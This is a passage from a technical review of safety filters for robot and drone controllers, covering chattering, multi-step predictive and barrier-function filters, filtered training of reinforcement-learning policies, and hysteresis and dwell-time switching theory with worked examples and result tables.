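After one second, the cart is at the limit and still moving forwards, so only full reverse will keep it from being over the limit a second later. The cart is then moving backwards, so full acceleration is safe again and the filter lets the policy's action through. This cycle repeats forever, even though the filter always makes the smallest correction available at the time. The cart satisfies the limit at every observation, but between observations it swings 12.5 centimetres to either side.

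### Counting future corrections

The filter above ignores the corrections it will have to make later. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* replaces its objective with a sum over the next M steps:

minimise w(0)·‖π(x₀) − u₀‖² + w(1)·‖π(x₁) − u₁‖² + … + w(M−1)·‖π(x_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}‖²,

where x₀, x₁ and so on are the predicted states and w(j) is the weight on the correction j steps ahead. Setting M = 1 gives the original filter.

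In the cart example, the squared corrections during chattering alternate between 0 and 4 and average 2 per step. Holding the cart still at the limit requires a correction of 1 on every step, so the squared corrections average 1. A filter that looks far enough ahead therefore favours holding still. It corrects every action instead of every other one, but each correction is half as large.

The filter also needs a forecast of the actions the policy will propose in future states. The paper's method gets one by running the policy on the model for M steps without the filter. This is possible when the policy is a neural network, but not when it is a human operator. The forecast is approximate, partly because the machine will visit different states when the filter is on. The experiments gave later corrections less weight.

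A filter can also penalise changes in the action directly, as an earlier one for miniature racing cars did. This penalty smooths the motion everywhere, including far from any limit. In one simulation, a controller followed a fast but safe reference path. A filter with this penalty pulled it well off the path, while the one-step and multi-step filters did not interfere.

### Measuring chattering on a drone

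Earlier work on safety filters had described chattering only in words. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* proposes two measures of chattering and jerky motion, and two of how much the filter intervenes:

- The input-rate norm takes each change in the applied action from one step to the next, divides it by the length of the step, and combines the results as the square root of the sum of squares.
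- The maximum correction is the largest single change the filter makes to a proposed action.
- The magnitude of corrections is the square root of the sum of all squared corrections.
- The number of corrections counts the steps on which the filter changed the action by more than a set tolerance.

After 100 changes of action, the chattering cart has an input-rate norm of 20, while a stationary cart has a norm of 0. Because the norm grows with the length of the run and includes fast changes that the task requires, it is best for comparing runs of the same task and length.

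The real-world test used a Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. Its reference path ran back and forth, 1.5 metres to either side of the centre, but the limits kept the drone within 0.75 metres of the centre and below 0.5 metres per second. The filter acted 25 times a second. The drone made five flights with each version, and each flight had 497 time steps.

| Filter | Input-rate norm | Magnitude of corrections (m) | Maximum correction (m) | Number of corrections |
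|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| One-step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One-step with penalty on changes | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Two-step | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Five-step | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten-step | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

The one-step filter increased the input-rate norm almost twelvefold. Extending the filter's foresight to ten steps removed most of that increase and cut the drone's peak-to-peak motion near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. As in the cart example, the ten-step filter made more corrections, but smaller ones. The norm was still more than twice its unfiltered value, so some extra movement remained.

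The drone flew with a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller based on a linear model, so these flights are not evidence about learned policies. The simulations tested policies trained with PPO and SAC as well as the classical controller. Each had to move a cart along a track while keeping a pole within 9.2 degrees of vertical. The multi-step filter reduced the input-rate norm by up to 73 per cent compared with the one-step filter, which chattered even though the model was nearly exact. The tests used only starting states from which the unfiltered controller broke the limits at least five times, so they don't show how often chattering would occur in ordinary use. Looking ten steps ahead also took about 60 per cent more computing time.

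### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, avoids the need for a long plan. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h,

where γ is a positive constant. For a system that is affine in the action, dh/dt equals L_f h + L_g h·a. The first term is how fast h changes without any action, and L_g h is the effect of the action on that rate. The filter solves

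minimise ½‖a − π(x)‖² subject to L_f h + L_g h·a ≥ −γ·h.

This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. For the rail robot, whose action is its speed, h can be the distance left to the limit. The condition then limits the robot's speed towards the limit to at most γ times that distance. With γ = 1 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

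The rail robot doesn't chatter behind this filter, because it slows down as it approaches the boundary. Even with an observation only every 0.05 seconds, it never overshoots as long as γ is at most 20. But the rail is an easy case, because the action always has the same direct effect on h. In general, when a proposal falls short of the condition, the size of the smallest correction is the shortfall divided by the size of L_g h, so the correction can be very large when L_g h is close to zero.

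### Barrier filters that act in discrete steps

The guarantee for a barrier filter assumes that the filter recalculates continuously, but a real filter checks an action at one instant, and the machine holds that action until the next check. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…*, studied how this can cause chattering.

Their simulation used a model of a drone with position p and velocity v, where the action directly affects only the velocity. The safe set was an ellipse, with h = 1 − 1.31p² − 4v². Differentiating gives

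dh/dt = −2.62·p·v − 8v·(dv/dt).

When v = 0, both terms are zero whatever the action, so near the boundary the filter accepts any action the policy proposes. One step later, v is small but nonzero. The action now affects h only slightly, so meeting the filter's condition may require a very large action, especially if the drone has already slipped outside the ellipse. The drone holds that action for a full step, which can push v back through zero and start the cycle again.

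In the simulation, the policy proposed a constant action of −0.1 and the filter acted 1,000 times a second. The filtered action swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the drone left the safe set. In a test on a real drone, the policy reduced the thrust by a constant 5 per cent of the drone's weight, and the filter had to stop the drone from sinking to the floor. The filter's adjustments to the thrust ranged from −14 to +37 per cent of the weight, and the drone again left the safe set. The policy's proposal never changed during either test, so it could not have caused the jitter.

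Brunke and colleagues tested three remedies on the same drone:

- A penalty pulls the action towards a known safe backup policy, more strongly as L_g h approaches zero. The thrust adjustments during chattering shrank to between −0.16 and +2 per cent of the drone's weight, and it stayed in the safe set. Very close to zero the backup takes over completely, at a single threshold with no hysteresis. The backup policy must also be able to move the drone out of this region, or it will stay in control forever.
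- Rotating the safe set moves the states in which the action has no effect to places where the policy is harmless. This prevented both chattering and violations, but a rotated barrier function may no longer be valid, so designers must check it again.
- Replacing the ellipse with a shape made of straight edges can ensure that the action always affects every edge's barrier function. The drone did not chatter. It briefly left the new shape but stayed inside the original ellipse. The new shape also excluded a large part of the ellipse.

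Shorter time steps help when the action sets the velocity directly, as on the rail. For that case, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove that after k steps of length Δt,

h ≥ (1 − γΔt)ᵏ·h₀ − μ/(γΔt),

where h₀ is the starting value and μ bounds the error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, so any violation does too. The theorem doesn't cover the drone, whose thrust affects its position only through its velocity, and there even steps of a thousandth of a second did not prevent chattering.

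### Training with the filter in place

Another option is to train the policy with the filter it will later use. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) filtered every action during training, subtracted α times the squared correction from the reward, and started each episode in a state that the filter could keep safe. For comparison, they trained other policies without a filter, subtracting a fixed penalty β for each step that broke a limit. They used PPO to train all the policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, and used the filter with all of them in the final test.

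| Training | Return (at most 250) | Input-rate norm | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

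Filtering nearly eliminated violations during training, but smoothness depended mainly on the size of the penalty. An ordinary penalty without a filter worked almost as well as the largest correction penalty. In flights with a real drone, the policy trained with β = 1 and no filter was the smoothest. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports an input-rate norm of 143.8 for that policy, compared with 154.0 to 234.8 for the policies trained with the filter and 237.3 for the policy with neither. The smoothest policy's return was only about 1 per cent below the best. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the real task was simpler and that this policy was unusually cautious.

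Filtering alone gives a policy little incentive to stop pushing against the limit. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* explains that a filter can turn different proposals into the same action, which then earns the same reward. For instance, when the cart is at the limit and moving forwards, the filter applies full reverse whether the policy proposes +1 or 0. The policy may also lack information about where the obstacle is, in which case it can't learn to steer around it.

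The humanoid paper fine-tuned two existing motion-tracking policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, behind a barrier filter. Compared with further training without a filter, filtering alone made SONIC's commands less than half as variable but TWIST2's about 22 per cent more variable. The full method, CoFiT, also penalises corrections and gives the policy information about the nearest constraint and the filter's recent corrections. It produced the smoothest commands for both policies in simulation. TWIST2 was in violation 1.7 per cent of the time with CoFiT, compared with 19.3 per cent with filtering alone.

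In tests on a real humanoid reaching near a basketball, the TWIST2 policy trained without the filter thrashed so violently that operators had to stop five of its ten trials. With CoFiT, they did not have to stop any of the ten. They also did not have to stop any SONIC trials with either kind of training, but CoFiT increased SONIC's tracking error from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres.

Filtered training can also make a policy dependent on the filter. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random tasks in which an agent had to reach a goal without hitting anything. An agent trained only with a filter succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time behind the filter but 38.7 per cent without it. An agent trained with neither a filter nor a safety reward did better without the filter, at 51.4 per cent. Adding a reward term for safe proposals to filtered training raised success without the filter to 92.7 per cent.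 Training with the reward term alone gave 91.9 per cent, so the agent learned most of its safe behaviour from the reward.

The reverse mismatch also matters. In *FAITH* (2026), return fell when the policy was run with a safety filter it had not been trained through.

### A proof about return

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering during training need not limit how well a policy can eventually perform, though many researchers had assumed it does. The theorem requires a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. This set contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

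The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so they earn the same reward, and it corrects every other policy to make it safe. The best behaviour in the filtered environment is therefore the best safe behaviour overall. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems will eventually find it if rewards are bounded, the environment doesn't change over time and every episode starts in the safe set.

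Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated car on two tasks. One of their filters tested each action by simulating whether a fallback policy could still bring the car to a safe state afterwards. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the final policies scored at least as well as those trained without a filter.

The theorem doesn't guarantee smooth behaviour, because it concerns only the reward. In the cart example, suppose the reward each second is the cart's position. The chattering cart reaches the limit after one second and is there at every later observation, so no safe policy can earn more. To come to rest at the limit, the cart would have to be slightly short of it for at least one observation, which would reduce its total reward. The best policy behind a perfect filter therefore alternates between full acceleration and full reverse forever. If designers add a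 penalty for changes in the action, the theorem applies to the new reward, and a smoother policy may be optimal. Some filters instead guarantee a smooth output.

### Getting stuck on the boundary

A barrier filter can also fail in the opposite way, by holding the machine still. Stopping at the limit is correct on the rail, but not for a floor robot whose policy drives it straight towards a goal behind an obstacle. The filter removes the part of the robot's velocity that points into the obstacle, and the rest carries the robot around the side. If the robot meets the obstacle head-on, no velocity remains, and it stops.

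*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for these unwanted equilibria, where the filtered system comes to rest away from its goal. An equilibrium occurs on the boundary wherever the policy's intended motion is exactly opposite to the filter's correction. This condition doesn't depend on γ or on which barrier function describes the safe set, so changing either will not remove the equilibrium.

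Many of these equilibria are harmless in practice. For systems with two state variables and an obstacle of finite size, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of equilibria is always odd. If there is one, it is a saddle point, and almost any disturbance will push the system away from it. If there are three, two are saddle points, but the third can trap the system. For one nonconvex obstacle, they found such a trap with every controller that would otherwise reach the goal. A filter can also introduce limit cycles, although in two dimensions engineers can rule these out by tuning the filter.

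Noise frees a robot from a saddle point, much as it does at a repelling surface, but not from a stable equilibrium. Han, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Eliminating Persistent Boundary Residence via Matrosov-Type Auxiliary Functions*, explain that small disturbances there die out and the system returns to the equilibrium. They add a second condition to the filter, using a quantity W that stays between −M and M. Near the boundary, W must keep changing at a rate of at least η. W would eventually reach one of its limits, so the system has to move away from the boundary within 2M/η. With M = 1 and η = 0.5 per second, for example, the system can stay near the boundary for at most four seconds.

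Han and colleagues note that the system may still return to the boundary after leaving it. Their condition could therefore turn a permanent stop into a slow oscillation.

Measures of chattering will not detect a stuck robot, because its input-rate norm is zero. The magnitude of corrections would still grow, since the filter must cancel the policy's action at every step. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes another failure that even this magnitude might not reveal. A filter can keep the constrained part of the state within its limit while other parts grow without bound, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter.

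Mestres and colleagues assume a controller that would reach its goal from any starting point without the filter. Learned policies rarely come with that guarantee, but they can adapt to the filter if they are trained with it in place. A robot that stops at an obstacle gets little reward, and under the assumptions of Oh and colleagues' theorem, the best policy takes a safe route around it if that brings more reward. The agent still has to find that route by exploring.

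## What hysteresis and dwell time guarantee

A safety filter that hands control to a backup at a single threshold can switch at every time step. Hysteresis and dwell time restrict that switching. Most theorems about them concern stability, meaning that the state stays bounded and eventually settles. Staying on the permitted side of a limit is a different requirement, and it can conflict with stability on the rail.

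### Flow sets and jump sets

*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) defines a switched system as a family of continuous-time subsystems, or modes, each with its own differential equation, plus a rule for switching between them. It surveys three problems: whether the system is stable under any switching, whether it is stable under certain useful kinds of switching, and how to construct a rule that makes it stable. Hysteresis and dwell time belong mainly to the second problem because each restricts how the system can switch.

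Hysteresis also needs memory, so the current mode has to be part of the state. Sanfelice (2025), in *Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, describes a general model with four parts:

- the flow set, which contains the states that can change continuously,
- the flow map, which gives their velocity,
- the jump set, which contains the states that can change instantly, and
- the jump map, which gives the new state after a jump.

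For example, suppose the rail robot turns back at the limit, x = 0, and drives right again only once it reaches −0.2. Its state is its position x together with its mode:

| Mode | Flow set | Velocity | Jump set | Mode after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | x ≤ 0 | +1 | x ≥ 0 | Left |
| Left | x ≥ −0.2 | −1 | x ≤ −0.2 | Right |

At x = −0.1 the robot could be driving either way, depending on which threshold it reached last.

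Because this model counts elapsed time and jumps separately, it can represent Zeno behaviour, meaning infinitely many switches in a finite time. If both of the robot's thresholds were at 0, a robot at 0 in right mode would jump to left mode, where it would again be in the jump set, and it would keep jumping forever without any time passing.

*Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, by Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel, develops a full stability theory for such models, including controllers that use logic and timers. A dwell time can be added with one more state variable, a timer that grows at rate 1 between jumps and returns to 0 at each jump. The jump set then includes only states in which the timer has reached the dwell time.

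### How switching between stable modes can destabilise

Two modes that are each stable can be unstable together. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give an example with two state variables, x and y:

mode 1: ẋ = −0.1x + y, ẏ = −2x − 0.1y
mode 2: ẋ = −0.03x + y, ẏ = −x − 0.03y.

In both modes the state spirals clockwise towards the origin. The spiral is nearly circular in mode 2 and about 1.4 times as tall as it is wide in mode 1.

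Suppose the state starts at (1, 0) in mode 1. After a quarter turn, which takes 1.11 seconds, it reaches (0, −1.27). The system then switches to mode 2, although another quarter turn in mode 1 would have brought the state closer to the origin. Mode 2 carries the state through the remaining three quarters of a turn in 4.71 seconds, to (1.10, 0), about 10 per cent further out than it started. After ten such cycles, the state is 2.6 times its starting distance from the origin.

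Each mode has its own Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always decreases while that mode is active. The function is 2x² + y² for mode 1 and x² + y² for mode 2. During the quarter turn in mode 1, mode 1's function falls from 2 to 1.6, but mode 2's rises from 1 to 1.6. The next switch comes before mode 2 has removed the whole increase.

### The average dwell-time theorem

The obvious remedy is to wait longer between switches. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes the intuition that switching injects energy and slow switching gives the stable modes time to dissipate it. Morse used a fixed dwell time in the 1990s, and a long enough dwell time always ensures stability for a suitable family of stable linear modes.

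Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that the wait only has to be long enough on average. If N(t, T) is the number of switches between times t and T, their condition is

N(t, T) ≤ N₀ + (T − t)/τ_a,

where τ_a is the average dwell time and N₀ is the chatter bound. *Stabilizing switching signals* describes N₀ as a reserve of switches. With N₀ = 3 and τ_a = 2 seconds, the system can switch three times in quick succession, but if it does, it can then switch only once every two seconds.

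The theorem needs a Lyapunov function V_p for each mode p, which is small only when the state is near the origin. It also needs two constants. One is a decay rate λ (not the Lagrange multiplier of earlier sections) such that V_p falls at a rate of at least 2λ while mode p is active:

dV_p/dt ≤ −2λ·V_p.

The other is a factor μ that limits how much the functions can disagree:

V_p(x) ≤ μ·V_q(x) for all modes p and q and every state x.

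The system is then stable whenever τ_a is greater than ln μ/(2λ). Hespanha and Morse state only that some finite τ_a is long enough, but the formula follows from a short argument.

Suppose the system runs from time 0 to time T and switches N times. Let V be the Lyapunov function of whichever mode is active. Between switches, V shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ. At a switch the state doesn't move, but V changes to the new mode's function, which can be up to μ times as large. Altogether,

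V(T) ≤ μᴺ · e^(−2λT) · V(0).

Replacing N with its largest permitted value, N₀ + T/τ_a, gives

V(T) ≤ μ^(N₀) · e^((ln μ/τ_a − 2λ)·T) · V(0).

The exponent is negative, so V shrinks to zero, exactly when τ_a > ln μ/(2λ).

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5, the bound is ln 4, or 1.39 seconds. If τ_a is 2 seconds, V at least halves about every 2.3 seconds in the long run. If τ_a is 1 second, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the system may still be stable.

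The chatter bound N₀ doesn't affect the required τ_a, but it affects how far the state can move before it settles. With μ = 4 and N₀ = 3, the factor μ^(N₀) is 64. If V is roughly the square of the distance from the origin, the state could first move to eight times its starting distance. Della Rossa and Tanwani prove that no single bound on this initial movement covers every N₀, unless the modes are stable under all switching, however fast.

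The bound also depends on the choice of Lyapunov functions. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses linear programming to find bounds for linear modes. For the two spirals, a simple choice is V₁ = (2x² + y²)/√2 and V₂ = x² + y², which gives μ = √2. The slower decay rate is 0.06, so the theorem requires an average dwell time above 5.8 seconds.

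For the same pair, Della Rossa and Tanwani prove that a fixed dwell time of 2.1 seconds is enough. The unstable cycle switches every 2.9 seconds on average, so it would pass a test for an average dwell time of 2.1 seconds with N₀ = 2. It fails the fixed dwell-time test because each stay in mode 1 lasts only 1.11 seconds. An engineer who has verified a fixed dwell time therefore can't assume the same number is safe as an average.

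### Why hysteresis cannot switch infinitely fast

*Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003) explains that with a fixed dwell time, the system has to keep the active controller until the time is up, even if that controller is performing badly. In a nonlinear system, the state can even become infinite during the wait. For example, if a mode obeys ẋ = x² and starts at x = 1, the state becomes infinite after one second.

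Their alternative applies to a system with several candidate controllers, each designed for a different model of the machine. A supervisor keeps a running error score for each model, which is low when the model has been predicting the machine's behaviour well. It keeps the current controller until the score of that controller's model is at least 1 + h times the lowest score, where h is a positive hysteresis constant. It then switches to the controller whose model has the lowest score. With h = 0.5, the current model's score has to be at least 50 per cent above the lowest before the supervisor switches.

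This rule excludes Zeno behaviour if the scores are continuous and never fall below some positive number ε. Just after a switch, the active controller has the lowest score. Before the next switch, its score must exceed the lowest by at least h·ε, and continuous scores take time to move that far apart. On any finite interval where the scores remain continuous, this time has a positive minimum, so only finitely many switches can occur. If the scores could approach zero, the required gap would shrink with them, and infinitely many switches could occur in a finite time. Hespanha and Morse therefore add a small positive constant to every score.

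Hespanha and colleagues also limit the number of switches. Suppose there are m controllers and the scores never decrease. Between times t and T,

N ≤ 1 + m + (m/ln(1 + h)) · ln(s(T)/s_min(t)),

where s(T) is any one controller's score at the end and s_min(t) is the lowest score at the start. With two controllers and a tenfold rise in the score, there can be at most 51 switches if h = 0.1 and at most 9 if h = 1.

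The proof follows one controller that the supervisor chooses repeatedly. When the supervisor drops it, its score is 1 + h times its successor's. When the supervisor last chose this controller, the successor's score was at least as high, and scores never decrease. So the controller's score must grow by a factor of at least 1 + h between one choice and the next, which can happen only a limited number of times before the score passes s(T). With m controllers, at least one must account for about N/m of the switches, so this limit also bounds N.

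In practice, the scores can decrease, because the supervisor gives old errors less and less weight. The proof handles this by multiplying every score by the same growing factor. This doesn't change the supervisor's choices, since the rule depends only on ratios between scores.

Earlier analyses had relied on switching eventually stopping, which noise usually prevents. Hespanha and Morse showed instead that hysteresis produces an average dwell time of

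τ_a = ln(1 + h)/(2κm),

where 2κ is the rate at which the supervisor forgets old errors. With two controllers and κ = 0.1 per second, h = 0.5 gives 1.01 seconds, and h = 0.75 gives 1.40, just above the 1.39 seconds in the earlier example. They conclude that if κ/ln(1 + h) is small enough, every signal in the system stays bounded for any bounded noise and disturbance.

That result assumes that one model in a finite list is exactly right. Hespanha and colleagues extended it to a continuous range of models with small errors. They divided the range into finitely many parts and applied hysteresis to the best score in each.

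### The rail robot with two thresholds

With a single threshold and an observation every 0.05 seconds, the rail robot switched 20 times a second. Suppose it instead switches to left mode at 0 and to right mode at −0.2, and reacts instantly. It takes 0.2 seconds to cross the gap in either direction, so it switches five times a second. Its average distance from the limit is 0.1 metres. Each metre further right earns 1 more reward per second, so the robot averages 0.1 less reward per second than it would standing still at the limit.

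A wider gap reduces switching but costs more reward:

| Gap between thresholds (m) | Switches per second | Mean distance from the limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

With speed v and gap w, the robot switches v/w times a second at a mean distance of w/2 from the limit. The product is v/2 whatever the gap, so at a speed of 1 metre per second, halving the switching rate doubles the mean distance. Moving both thresholds further from the limit makes the product larger. To reduce both the switching rate and the distance, the robot would have to drive more slowly near the limit, which this two-speed policy can't do.

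The robot overshoots both thresholds when it takes readings only at intervals. With a reading every 0.05 seconds and the same starting point as before, it moves between −0.23 and 0.02 metres, switches four times a second and breaks the limit twice a second, compared with ten times a second under single-threshold switching. Moving the upper threshold to −0.05 stops it from breaking the limit. The robot then stays between −0.23 and −0.03 and switches five times a second, but the mean distance rises to 0.13 metres, and the product of mean distance and switching rate rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

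The margin between the upper threshold and the limit has to cover the distance the robot can travel before it reacts, plus any sensor error. For a robot moving at up to 1 metre per second, with observations every 0.05 seconds, one further step of delay and a sensor error of up to 0.01 metres, the margin should be at least 0.11 metres.

Sensor noise also sets a minimum gap. If readings can be wrong by 0.01 metres in either direction, noise can shorten the distance between switches by up to 0.02 metres. With a gap of 0.2 metres, the robot still has to travel at least 0.18 metres between switches, which takes 0.18 seconds. If the gap were less than 0.02 metres, noise alone could make the robot switch back and forth.

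Hysteresis only slows the oscillation at an attracting surface like this one, because the robot keeps returning. At a repelling surface, it can end the oscillation. In Sontag's example of a point at the top of a circle, sensor errors could keep reversing the point's direction. If the point instead keeps its direction unless it appears to be more than 0.05 past the top on the wrong side, and the sensor error is at most 0.01, it reverses at most once and then travels to the bottom. Sanfelice describes a more general version, synergistic control, in which the system has several Lyapunov functions, each with its own controller. If the system gets stuck under one controller at a point that isn't the target, another function has a lower value there, and the system switches to that function's controller.

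### How a dwell time can break the limit

Now suppose the robot has a single threshold at 0 and a dwell time of 0.2 seconds, and again reacts instantly once the dwell time has passed. If it has been driving right for at least 0.2 seconds when it reaches 0, it switches to left mode immediately. It gets to −0.2 before it can switch back, and it returns to 0 just as the next switch becomes possible. This is the same motion as with hysteresis, with five switches a second.

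However, a small push can change this permanently. Suppose something knocks the robot 0.15 metres to the right while it is driving left. When the dwell time ends, the robot is at −0.05 metres, which is below the limit, so it switches to right mode. It must then drive right for 0.2 seconds, and it passes the limit after 0.05 seconds. By the time it can turn back, it is at 0.15 metres. It then drives back to −0.05 metres and repeats the cycle indefinitely, spending three quarters of its time over the limit.

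In the worst case, the robot switches to right mode just before the limit, then travels 0.2 metres past it because the dwell time prevents a corrective switch. When the robot returns to its starting point, the same thing happens again.

A dwell time determines how wide the robot's swings are, but not where they occur. A longer dwell time deepens the worst violation by the robot's speed times the extra time. If two modes needed a dwell time of 1.39 seconds for stability, as in the earlier example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel 1.39 metres into a forbidden region before it could switch.

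### Making only the return wait

The problem disappears if only the return to right mode has to wait. The robot turns left as soon as it reaches the limit, stays in left mode for at least 0.2 seconds, and switches back only if it is below the limit. The table compares the three rules before the same push and after it, once the robot has settled into a regular cycle again.

| Rule | Range before the push (m) | Range after the push (m) |
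|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at 0 and −0.2 | −0.2 to 0 | −0.2 to 0 |
| Dwell time of 0.2 s in both modes | −0.2 to 0 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Wait of 0.2 s in left mode only | −0.2 to 0 | −0.2 to 0 |

Runtime-assurance designs such as Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, follow this pattern. Simplex pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. The verified controller takes over immediately when the state gets close to the edge of the region in which it can keep the machine safe. If the design lets the high-performance controller resume, it can first require a minimum wait, a stricter threshold or both. The delay reduces performance but doesn't endanger the machine, because the verified controller can keep it safe for as long as necessary.

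The takeover point matters as much as the timer. Unlike the rail robot, a cart has inertia, so the verified controller must take over before the cart reaches the limit. If it takes over too late, no rule about when to return control to the learned policy will prevent the violation.

A one-sided wait still excludes Zeno behaviour, because every round trip includes a full wait. But it allows two switches in quick succession, one back to the high-performance mode and one away from it, so a wait of τ guarantees an average dwell time of only τ/2, with N₀ = 2. If stability requires an average dwell time above 1.39 seconds, the wait must be longer than 2.77 seconds.

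### Conditions behind the theorems

These guarantees rest on conditions that may not hold for a learned policy:

- Every mode has to be stable by itself. Neither of the rail robot's modes is, since each would drive it away forever. The average dwell-time theorem therefore says nothing about this robot, and the results above depend only on its known speed.
- Engineers have to know the decay rate and μ. If λ in the earlier example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the required average dwell time would double to 2.77 seconds. A neural network policy rarely comes with a Lyapunov function from which to calculate either number.
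- The modes have to share a resting point. A policy that drives to a goal and a backup that stops the machine where it is generally don't. Baradaran and Teel, in *Omega-limit sets and robust stability for switched systems with distinct equilibria*, study modes with different resting points. They describe the set of states that the system approaches if it switches slowly enough on average, but it need not settle at a single point.
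- Noise and disturbances have to be bounded. If sensor errors follow a bell curve, a large enough error will occasionally cross any hysteresis gap.

Even when all these conditions hold, a stable system can still exceed a limit. In the spiral example, mode 1 carries the state from (1, 0) to (0, −1.27) before it spirals inwards. If there were a wall at y = −1.2, the state would hit it without any switching. Engineers have to prove separately that the limit holds in each mode and at each switch. Hespanha and Morse's result for noisy systems guarantees that the signals stay bounded, but the bound could be well above the limit the system must stay within.

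Reward doesn't appear in these theorems either. They give a switching rate slow enough for stability, but not the rate that earns the most reward. A long dwell time can hold the system in a mode that earns little reward, and a wide hysteresis gap keeps the rail robot away from the most rewarding positions.

### Chatter despite a smoothed hysteresis

A simulation study in adaptive control shows how a hysteresis-like device can fall short when no theorem covers its design. An adaptive controller estimates unknown properties of a machine while running it. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) simulated a small mass attached to a spring and a damper. The mass had to follow a target that moved into a circular pillar and stopped inside it, but the mass was not allowed to touch the pillar. The controller was not given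 the strength of the spring or the damper, and in a second problem it was not given the mass either.

One of their designs, the error-based safety filter, blends two corrections. Far from the pillar it uses a mild correction that assumes the controller's estimates are already good. Close to the pillar it uses a strong one that allows for the worst possible errors. If the blending zone between them is thin, the strong correction can push the mass across it to where the mild correction applies. The mass then drifts back and the cycle repeats, so the system chatters even though the blended correction changes continuously.

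Fisher and colleagues tried to prevent it by adjusting the width of the zone. The zone widens when the machine's motion departs from what the controller expects, and narrows as the difference shrinks. In the first problem, they used a time constant of 0.01 seconds for widening and 2 seconds for narrowing. They describe this slow narrowing as a smoothed form of hysteresis. They tuned the settings by hand.

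The mass stayed clear of the pillar, but in both problems the control force still chattered visibly as the mass approached it. The controller acted 100 times a second, and once the zone had become thin, the blend could change from fully mild to fully strong in a single time step if the estimates were still poor. The chatter disappeared with shorter time steps.

It also disappeared when Fisher and colleagues kept the rate at 100 updates a second but used incoming data to narrow the possible values of the unknown properties, so the worst-case correction could be less extreme.

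Their other design, the error-based safety buffer, produced no chatter in the first problem and needed no special tuning to avoid it. When the tracking error is larger, it keeps the machine's reference motion further from the pillar, so it doesn't blend two corrections. However, it requires an exact model of how the input affects the machine, so it can't handle the second problem. It also requires the permitted region to be wide enough for the initial uncertainty.

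The failure is consistent with the hysteresis theorems, because the filter had neither two fixed switching thresholds nor a minimum time between changes. Fisher and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the filter keeps the machine safe however the zone's width varies, but they do not bound how fast the correction can change. They leave a principled way of choosing the width to future work.

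## Replacing the switch with a continuous rule

Hysteresis and dwell time limit how often the controller jumps from one action to its opposite. Other methods replace the jump with a gradual change in action as the machine nears the limit. Control engineers developed these methods for sliding-mode controllers, and researchers have since built counterparts for neural network policies.

### The boundary layer

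Suppose the rail robot drives at full speed far from the limit, but within a distance φ of the limit its velocity is −x/φ. Below the limit, this is the same slowdown that the barrier filter produces with γ = 1/φ, and the robot can stand still at x = 0. Engineers call this ramp a boundary layer, and Slotine and Sastry's *Tracking control of non-linear systems using sliding surfaces* (1982) is an early source. Unlike hysteresis, a boundary layer needs a motor that can run at intermediate speeds.

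With an observation every 0.05 seconds, each step inside the ramp multiplies the robot's distance from the limit by 1 − 0.05/φ. The error dies out only if this number lies between −1 and 1, so φ must exceed 0.025 metres. With one step of delay, the position follows

x_{k+1} = x_k − (0.05/φ)·x_{k−1},

and the error dies out only if φ exceeds 0.05.

| Half-width φ (m) | Error multiplier, no delay | Behaviour without delay | Behaviour with one step of delay |
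|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.5 | Chatters | Chatters |
| 0.04 | −0.25 | Overshoots, then settles | Chatters |
| 0.05 | 0 | Reaches the limit in one step | Swings without dying out |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Settles without overshoot | Overshoots, then settles |
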